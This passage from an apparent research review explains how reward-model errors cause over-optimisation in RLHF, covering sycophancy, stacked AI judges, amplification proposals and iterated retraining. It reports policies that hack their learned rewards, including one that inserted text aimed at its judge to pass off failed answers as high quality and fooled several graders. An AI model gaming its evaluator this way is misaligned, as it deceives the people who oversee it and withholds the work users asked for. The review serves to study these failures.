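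If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. This generalises the earlier point that independent normal noise slows the improvement but cannot reverse it. Independence is essential, as one of the paper's counterexamples shows. In it, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors, so stricter selection never raises the average true reward above 1.

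The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores, using a method originally designed to find jailbreaks. The highest-scoring text they found was only about 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

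Real systems therefore seem to violate the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true quality. If the errors were independent and light-tailed, they would not have produced the over-optimisation that researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that whatever causes a large error in an answer's reward often also makes the answer worse, though they can't rule out that other reward models have heavy-tailed errors.

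### When raters reward the wrong feature

Errors are likely to depend on quality when many answers share a feature that raters happened to reward. The economist Joshua Gans models this case. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

r = α · q + (1 − α) · s

where q is the answer's true quality, s is a spurious feature and α measures how well the reward is aligned with quality. After KL-penalised training, answers of quality q have their probability multiplied by exp(αq/β) and by a second factor, the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among answers of that quality. If the spurious feature is independent of quality, the second factor is the same for good and bad answers and cancels out. Training then still improves quality, only more slowly. The harm comes from a feature that is more common in bad answers.

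Suppose the feature is a confident tone. In the comparisons, confident answers were usually right, so the reward model learned to give 0.2 for being right and 0.8 for sounding confident. On new prompts, half the policy's answers are right, but only 5% of the right answers sound confident, compared with 50% of the wrong ones. Training at β = 1 lowers the share of right answers from 50% to 45%, and β = 0.2 lowers it to 26%. At β = 0.05 the share rises to 85%, because answers that are both right and confident score highest. A spurious feature therefore does lasting damage only if the policy can't easily combine it with quality.

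*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for how much training changes the frequency of any unwanted trait:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers with the trait before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for answers with and without it, and Z is the average for all answers. Suppose a policy agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1. Training then raises agreement by 7.3 percentage points. If the policy had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward model would add 0.5 points. A policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training is therefore hard to shift in this way.

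A few extreme scores can make strong optimisation have the opposite effect to weak optimisation. Suppose half the answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of those score 0 while 1% score 8. Correcting answers score much higher on average, and only the averages matter when optimisation is weak, so training at β = 4 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. Stronger optimisation, at β = 1, raises it to 92% because of the few agreeing answers that score 8. A developer who tested only mild optimisation would expect stronger optimisation to lower the share further.

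The paper traces the bias back to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.28 and the reward model favours correction. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do with thumbs-up ratings, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

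The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so the researchers also tested it on public reward models. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising the learned reward therefore made the policy more truthful on most of the questions.

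Accuracy tests can miss spurious features because a judge may reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasoning of two language-model judges on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the rate of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was 62.4% for one judge and 36.9% for the other. The paper suggests that a policy can learn to exploit the cues such a judge relies on. That is plausible, but a judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

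### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

The theorems about regret describe the best policy for a learned reward, which training may never reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead follow how the policy changes during training. In their simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that sets its probability. The logit changes at a rate of

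probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Two kinds of error are therefore usually harmless. An answer that scores below the policy's average tends to lose probability, so an error in how far below average it scores rarely matters, unless it is actually the best answer. An answer that the policy almost never gives also has almost no influence on training, whatever its score. In the 10,000-answer example, 1,000 samples from the starting policy have only about a 10% chance of including the overrated answer. Shang and colleagues prove that these rare answers have little effect even in idealised training where every possible answer contributes to each update.

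This result is reassuring about short training runs but provides little evidence about long ones, because the longer training continues, the exponentially rarer an answer has to be before it can be safely ignored. In 250,000 samples from the starting policy, the overrated answer would appear about 25 times. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, which depend on these rare answers.

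Some errors in the reward model speed up learning by keeping the policy from getting stuck on mediocre answers. In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Its average reward is about −0.82, so both answers are well above average, but the mediocre answer's logit grows 89 times as fast because the policy gives it so much more often. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the best one is only 0.2 above average and has become even rarer, so escaping can take arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. By the same mechanism, wrongly giving a bad answer a decent score can hold the policy up for a long time, even if that answer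 never scores highest.

The theory covers a single prompt and a very simple policy, but an experiment with a real language model produced the same effect. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow pairs of instructions, which included starting the response with a verb. One version of the training gave half the reward for each instruction followed, while the other gave a reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit worked better in some other cases.

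### Accurate reward models that teach badly

A reward model can also rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of learning depends on the variance of the scores that the policy's own answers receive. If they all score nearly the same, no answer stands out from the average and the policy hardly changes. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

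1 / (variance)^(1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant would fix a reward model that was merely compressed. It would not help one that separates only answers the policy almost never gives. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one policy can be a poor teacher for another.

In the main experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward. The researchers made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful version of it by squeezing its scores together without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After all the rewards were normalised to a common scale, the reward variance was 0.11 for the squeezed version and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the ordinary models. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters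 improved more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

That advantage did not last. With longer training on the ordinary reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer a policy trains. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so accuracy is all that matters for that method, and a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice.

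Shang and colleagues tried to turn these ideas into a better test of reward models. Their version of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 different reward models each and checked how well the test predicted the improvement in true reward, which they again measured with a large reward model. Their measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

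## How errors pass from one stage to the next

In many of these experiments, the "true" reward came from a large reward model that had itself learned from people's judgements. Developers build similar chains for practical use. They train one judge model on people's judgements, use it to label data for a second judge, and train a policy on the second judge's verdicts. Stacking means running optimisation stages in sequence, so that each stage takes its target from the output of the one before. Ordinary RLHF is already a stack of two stages. Longer stacks are attractive because a model's labels cost far less than a person's, and because a trained assistant might help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. But an early mistake can reach the policy through stages that no person checks.

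### Three ways for errors to combine

Errors from one stage can cancel in the next. If three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90% of the time. Similarly, a network trained on enough of another model's labels can become more accurate than the labels if the mistakes in them are random, because random mistakes form no pattern for it to learn.

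Errors can also add up. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of combining ten decisions from models that each misbehave 1% of the time. If any single failure spoils the result, the process fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. One remedy, which CeSIA traces to a 2016 proposal by Paul Christiano, is to have several models do the same task. If three independent copies vote on each decision, a decision fails only 0.03% of the time, and all ten together 0.3%. However, voting only helps on questions the copies usually get right. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority gets it wrong 65% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same questions, so voting removes occasional errors better than shared ones.

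Errors do the most damage when the next stage's training selects for them. Suppose a judge badly overrates 1% of answers. If the next stage only learns to imitate the judge's verdicts on a random sample, about 1% of its examples will be wrong. But if the next stage trains a policy to raise the judge's score, the policy may end up giving answers from that 1% almost every time, because training favours answers the judge overrates. The damage from a judge's errors therefore can't be predicted from its error rate alone, and depends largely on whether the next stage imitates the judge or optimises against it. In a typical stack, each judge is trained to imitate the one before it, and the policy is then optimised against the last judge.

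### Proposals that stack on purpose

In the slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) proposed building reward functions for reinforcement learning by bootstrapping. An expert first trains a weak agent by demonstrating the task or giving feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions. A stronger agent learns from those decisions and joins the expert for the next round.

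The slides list problems to solve first. The expert must be able to train an agent weaker than itself. The learning must be robust, and it must work when only some episodes have a reward. Most importantly for how errors spread, the human and the agent, given extra time, must together outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. If the team inherits a flaw from its agent, it will train that flaw into the next agent. Christiano, who named the main function in a fragment of example code `hopefully_aligned_agent`, did not present any of this as settled.

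A version of the idea, called iterated amplification, worked in a test on small problems. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an expert broke each question into subquestions, and copies of the current agent answered them. The expert combined the answers, and the agent then trained to predict the combined answer directly. At first the agent's answers were random, so it could learn to answer only the questions that the expert could answer without help. Its answers to those questions then helped the expert with slightly harder ones, which the agent learned next. The training used no correct answers from outside this process.

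The five tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding where a number ends up after a fixed reshuffling of 64 numbers has been applied up to 64 times. Errors could have grown quickly in the reshuffling task, because a question about 64 reshuffles can be split into two about 32, each of those into two about 16, and so on, which makes 127 questions in all. If each answer independently introduced an error 0.1% of the time, the final answer would be wrong about 12% of the time. In the experiments, the agents learned all five tasks almost as fast as agents trained on the correct answers. They needed only tens of thousands of examples from the expert of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

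This is good evidence that a learner can build on its own answers for many rounds without drifting away from the truth. But the conditions were favourable, because the expert was a hand-written program that could split every question exactly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can do this with real tasks. Their agent also only imitated the combined answers, whereas in many important applications they expected to learn a reward function from the expert's team and train the agent to maximise it. The test therefore left out the kind of stage in which training searches for errors.

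In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a stack of training stages called recursive reward modelling. A user first trains an agent with an ordinary learned reward. That agent helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train an assistant for each with a learned reward.

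The user has to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the reward doesn't discourage the writing agent from sacrificing the plot to do better on what the assistants do check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it has missed. As the stack grows, the user does a smaller share of the work and depends more on the agents below.

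Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose every stage adds an error of 1% and passes on m times the error it received:

error at the next stage = 1% + m × error at this stage

After five stages, the error is 1.9% if m is 0.5, 5% if m is 1, and 31% if m is 2. With m at 0.5 it never exceeds 2%, while with m at 1 it keeps growing steadily. The remedies that Leike and colleagues suggest, such as ensembles of agents and agents trained to look for mistakes, are meant to keep m small. If they work, and reward modelling produces an aligned agent at each step, the whole stack is aligned by an argument like mathematical induction, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another.

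The induction needs more than a small average error, though, because training may find the few answers that a reward model overrates. The multiplier m therefore depends on how hard each stage optimises, and could be small in tests but large in a long training run. The argument is incomplete without a bound on the error for the answers that training finds.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects more broadly that Christiano's replies to individual problems seemed to make other problems worse. It also reports failing to find a consistent version of the whole scheme that worked. For example, when agents use voting to check one another's decisions, they make fewer mistakes but have less time and computing power for the task itself. The objection doesn't prove that a consistent version is impossible, but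 answering it would take a complete design rather than a separate fix for each problem.

Developers already use a simpler stack, AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that the policy can learn to exploit the judging model's blind spots. The survey also proposes that when judges and policies adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. If so, errors in AI feedback would not be independent and would therefore be unlikely to cancel out.

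### From Reddit votes to short stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, built a stack with three trained stages and measured its output. The chain started with readers' votes on Reddit. The data paired stories that people had written for the same prompt, and the story with more votes counted as better. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then froze this model and used it as the gold judge.

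The gold judge labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on these labels. Some gave only a verdict, and learned to copy the gold judge's verdicts through supervised training. Others wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and trained by reinforcement learning, using GRPO, with a reward for matching the gold judge's verdict whatever their reasoning.

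Finally, the smaller judges trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts did not cancel out, DPO trained the policy on the result. The policy kept writing new pairs as it changed, so the judge had to compare stories increasingly unlike the human-written ones it had learned from.

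The reasoning judges did better than the verdict-only judges on the fixed test at every size. At 4 billion parameters, the trained reasoning judge matched the gold judge's verdicts 83.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the untrained model. However, the verdict-only judges usually did better as sources of reward. The gold judge compared stories from different points in every training run, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The table shows the highest rating a policy reached with a verdict-only judge minus the highest it reached with a reasoning judge of the same size.

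| Policy (billions of parameters) | Judge (billions of parameters) | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. By the Elo formula, the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 67% of the time with a lead of that size. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the number of comparisons. They don't show how much a second training run might have differed, because each judge had only one run per setting.

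More training could also make the judge less useful for training policies. The researchers saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge matched the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Policies trained with reasoning judges lost more of their gains late in training, finishing on average 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others. In one case of over-optimisation, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Over-optimisation also came sooner in larger policies. With the same reasoning judge, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and the two smallest near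 the end of training. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses faster, though the study didn't test this explanation.

Larger judges helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. With verdict-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 when its judge was the same size and at 1,719 when its judge had 14 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

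### How the more accurate judge can be the worse teacher

Raychev and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many.

Suppose two judges each choose the better story from pairs of short stories. One makes mistakes at random in 20% of pairs. The other's only flaw is that it always prefers a story that ends "it was all a dream", which in this example is always the worse story. If 5% of stories have that ending, exactly one story in a pair has it 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. The second judge is therefore right in 90.5% of pairs and scores higher on the test than the first, which is right in 80%.

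Training reverses the ranking of the two judges. The random judge's mistakes push the policy in no particular direction, so they mostly cancel out, though they slow learning. The flawed judge's mistakes all favour stories that end in a dream, so that ending spreads. Once half the policy's stories have it, the flawed judge is right in only 50% of pairs, while the random judge is still right in 80%. When every story ends in a dream, both stories in every pair have the same flaw, and the flawed judge is right in 100% of pairs. A developer who tested it only on the final policy's stories would find nothing wrong.

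Reasoning may have given the trained judges more room for flaws of this kind. GRPO rewarded them for reaching the right verdict on human-written stories, whatever reasoning they used, even if that reasoning would fail on a policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest this only as a hypothesis. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. A reasoning judge trained in another way might have worked better for training a policy.

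### Whether the gold judge favoured its own kind

The gold judge is a bigger problem for the comparison. It was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges and the policies, so it may have favoured stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues describe one way this could happen. On unfamiliar stories, a trained judge may fall back on the preferences it had before training. If the gold judge and the verdict-only judges share those preferences, they could agree about a policy's stories even when their verdicts no longer reflect the Reddit votes. The study did not test this.

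A small follow-up gives some support to this possibility. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, taken from the points where the gold judge had rated each policy highest. It chose the story from the policy with the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The gold judge's ratings for the same policies imply leads of 135 and 269 points, or win rates of about 69% and 82% under the Elo formula. So the advantage shrank or disappeared when the evaluator changed. But the follow-up used only one verdict per pair and a different set of criteria, and Raychev and colleagues call it inconclusive.

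The stories themselves are another reason for doubt. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. Readers on Reddit would probably have tired of that opening, even though the gold judge rated the stories highly. No person read the stories as part of the evaluation, so the results show that verdict-only judges raised the gold judge's ratings more, but not that they produced better writing.

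### How far the smaller judges could be from the votes

The gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time, and the best reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge 83.2% of the time. The study did not report how often the smaller judge agreed with the votes. Because both figures come from the same 1,000 pairs of stories, we can calculate the possible range for that agreement as an illustration.

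Each pair has only two possible verdicts. The smaller judge therefore agrees with the votes in two cases: when both links are right, and when both are wrong, because two reversals cancel. If the errors are independent, its agreement is

0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168 = 0.693

or about 69%. Dependent errors can move this figure a long way in either direction.

| Pairs on which the smaller judge departs from the gold judge | Calculation | Agreement with the votes |
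|---|---|---|
| only pairs the gold judge got right | 0.79 − 0.168 | 62% |
| independent of whether the gold judge was right | as above | 69% |
| only pairs the gold judge got wrong | 0.79 + 0.168 | 96% |

If the smaller judge agreed with the votes on more than 79% of pairs, it would have corrected some of the gold judge's errors. This could happen if it learned the main pattern in the gold judge's verdicts and not the exceptions, but it is more likely that the two judges often made errors on the same difficult pairs. Suppose the gold judge agrees with the votes on 95% of easy pairs and 63% of hard ones, while the smaller judge agrees with the gold judge on 98% and 68.4%. If half the pairs are easy, the averages are still 79% and 83.2%, but the smaller judge agrees with the votes on 74% of pairs, a smaller loss than the independent calculation suggests.

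With independent errors, further links would bring the verdicts steadily closer to chance. A third link of 83.2% would lower agreement from 69% to 63%, and a fourth to 58%. In general, if a₁, a₂ and so on are the rates of agreement at each link,

agreement with the votes = ½ + ½ × (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1) × …

All of these figures come from judges comparing human-written stories. They don't predict how well a judge will do on the policy's stories, because the policy generates its own stories in the last stage, and training can shift it toward those the judge gets wrong.

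### A policy that deceived the judge's teacher

In the story experiment, the gold judge could at least reveal that a policy was exploiting a smaller judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that deceived both judges, so the gold judge could not reveal the problem.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. Unlike the reasoning judges in the story experiment, the reasoning judges here began by learning to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then mainly improved the formatting of their output. After training,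 the smaller judges supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO.

Most policies with score-only judges eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge followed the usual pattern of rising and then falling sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Policies with reasoning judges seemed to succeed, as their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

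The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and found that it was no longer doing what users asked. Its answers consistently contained text aimed at the judge, which made the failure look justified and described the answer as high quality. Trial and error can produce such text even if a policy has no model of its grader.

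Earlier trials had produced deceptive answers, so the researchers had already included rules against them in the gold judge's instructions. They rewrote the instructions several times to target the new pattern, but the gold judge still gave the answers high scores. The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of far more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, came within a percentage point of o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts section as well.

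The gold judge's reasoning was essential. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first training them to copy that reasoning, the policies over-optimised as usual and the gold judge's scores fell. A plausible explanation is that a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an answer that deceives the copy is likely to deceive the gold judge too. The researchers did not test this directly, but it would explain why the more faithful copies led to the answers that best deceived the gold judge.

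Agreement on a fixed test did not predict any of this. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Score only, 14 billion, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, 8 billion | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
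| Reasoning copied from the gold judge, 4 billion | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning copied from the gold judge, 8 billion | 89.3 | kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement of the five, yet it trained the policy that did so well on Arena-Hard by deception.

Reasoning judges usually did worse than simpler ones in the story experiment and better here, but the difference may come from how they learned. Those in the story experiment learned by reinforcement learning alone, and judges of that kind led to over-optimisation in both studies. When the gold judge gave only verdicts, it gave higher ratings to policies trained by verdict-only judges, and when it reasoned, to policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning. Two studies with different tasks and training methods can't establish a rule, but a gold judge's ratings probably partly measure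 how closely the training judge resembles it.

### Whether longer stacks make errors worse

The Llama policy shows that optimising against one judge can find a weakness that the judge shares with its teacher model. The teacher may then also rate the policy highly, which hides the failure. This is worse than errors adding up, because every model in the chain can give a failing policy a high rating.

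Neither study shows that errors grow with the number of stages, because neither compared a longer chain with a shorter one. Raychev and colleagues could have tested this by training some of their smaller judges directly on the Reddit votes and others on the gold judge's labels for the same stories. If human readers then preferred the policies trained by the first group, the extra stage would have done harm. If they preferred those trained by the second, the gold judge would have removed more noise from the votes than its own errors added. The claim that errors compound rests on arguments and on calculations like those above, while the claim that a stack can correct itself rests mainly on toy problems that a program could split exactly.

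## Keeping the reward accurate while the policy changes

In both of those experiments, the trained judges stayed frozen while the policies trained against them, so a policy could keep exploiting an error until the end of the run. The alternative is to keep collecting judgements of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. This directly addresses distribution shift, because training moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, and the new comparisons use the answers it gives now.

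In the earlier example with 10,000 possible answers, the original comparisons rarely included the one overrated answer, but after training at β = 1 the policy gave it 54% of the time. If people now compare 100 random pairs of the policy's new answers, about 36 pairs will contain the overrated answer and a good one. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula will choose the good answer in about 26 of those. The reward model had given each of those 26 choices a probability of about one in 8,000, so retraining on the new comparisons will sharply lower the overrated answer's score. An error is therefore easy to find once the policy exploits it, as long as someone looks at the answers and can tell that they are bad.

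### Training a new agent on a finished reward

The fixed reward model that failed on Pong in the 2017 experiment had learned only from early play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested frozen reward models that had learned from play throughout training. In nine Atari games, agents first imitated human demonstrations, then trained on a reward model that the researchers kept updating with new comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most runs, software supplied the labels from the game's real score. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

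The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model had changed during training, even though its frozen reward model had learned from every comparison in the earlier run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour that raised the predicted reward but lowered the game score. The frozen model had no labels for the new agent's own behaviour, and the total number of labels can't explain the result. In the original runs, behaviour that exploited the reward model soon appeared in the clips for comparison, and the next update corrected the predicted reward for it. Those agents sometimes exploited their reward models too, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards.

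Fresh labels do not help if they reward the wrong behaviour. The human raters of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit at the restart.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why a learned reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail for a new one. In one experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run. The researchers always used 2,000 synthetic comparisons but varied how long the first agent trained between batches of comparisons, from one million steps in total to eight million. More training made the first agent better, but it made new agents worse when they trained from scratch on the finished reward. A likely reason is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the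 reward model learns little about the clumsy movement that every new agent starts with.

In a second experiment, an agent on a small grid with two rooms earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents rarely left it, so there was little data on the outer room, and a single network sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square in the inner room. Some new agents trained on a single network's reward did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. The first agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so the usual way of evaluating a learned reward would not have revealed the difference.

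These are simple environments, and the effect of longer practice did not appear in another grid. Still, the results show a weakness in retraining the reward model only on the latest behaviour. The reward may be accurate near the current policy and wrong everywhere else. That is good enough for a developer who keeps the policy and discards the reward model, but not for one who wants to use the reward model to train another policy.

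### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how far repeated retraining reduces over-optimisation in language models. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of a person, picks the better answer.
3. A new reward model trains on the comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained network.
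4. The policy trains on the learned reward for 6,000 steps of PPO.

This leaves three choices about what to carry over from earlier rounds.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | newest only; all of them; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's set |
| Reward for the policy | newest reward model; mean or lowest score from all models so far; one model with their averaged parameters |
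| Starting point for the policy | the previous round's final policy; a mixture of that policy and its own starting point; the original policy |

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds of each method with eight random seeds, except for one combination that had only four seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round, however the comparisons were combined. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed each round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

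Pooling all the comparisons worked best, and it was already ahead in the second round. By the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as much data as using only the newest comparisons, so part of its lead may come from quantity. But quantity is not the whole explanation for the benefit of retraining. Reward models that learned from only the newest 1,000 prompts also clearly improved on the first round, with no more data than the first reward model had. (This was the combination with four seeds.)

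Combining reward models was less useful. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters did noticeably better than using the newest model. With 160 million, by the fourth round, taking the mean or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the damage from earlier over-optimisation even though the reward model had improved, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The long training had left it with little variety in its answers, so it had few better ones to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. However, restarting discards the policy from each round and keeps only what the reward model has learned. Like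 the HalfCheetah agents, a restarted policy also needs a reward that works from the beginning of training, which may be another reason why keeping the old comparisons helped.

Wolf and colleagues point out that such rounds are not guaranteed to settle down. A small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, whose new answers then require another change in the reward model. Updating more often does not remove the problem. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms that updated on fresh choices after every batch improved at first and then collapsed. The paper's own algorithm, which alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, avoided the collapse with a small change to the policy's update rule. A simulator supplied the choices in these experiments too.

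### When nobody can label the new answers

In all these experiments, the policy's new behaviour could be evaluated correctly, because software read the Atari score and the gold reward model was right by definition. An unsupervised task has no such source of correct evaluations, and retraining can't provide one because it depends on having one already. If people label the answers but can't tell good ones from bad ones, retraining may even entrench the error. With the robot that only appeared to grasp an object, each round would have added more labels that wrongly marked the behaviour as good.

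Unlabelled behaviour might also help train the reward model, which would reduce the need for human labels. Ibarz and colleagues tried a leading semi-supervised technique on their unlabelled Atari frames, but it brought little improvement and made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique or the problem was at fault. As a compromise, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recalibrates a reward model at each step on one part of the data and then uses it to score the rest. This requires fewer human judgements, but it depends on the two parts being alike.

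The remaining remedies need no new human labels. Some reuse the original comparisons, some use checks run by a program, and some use features inside the policy.

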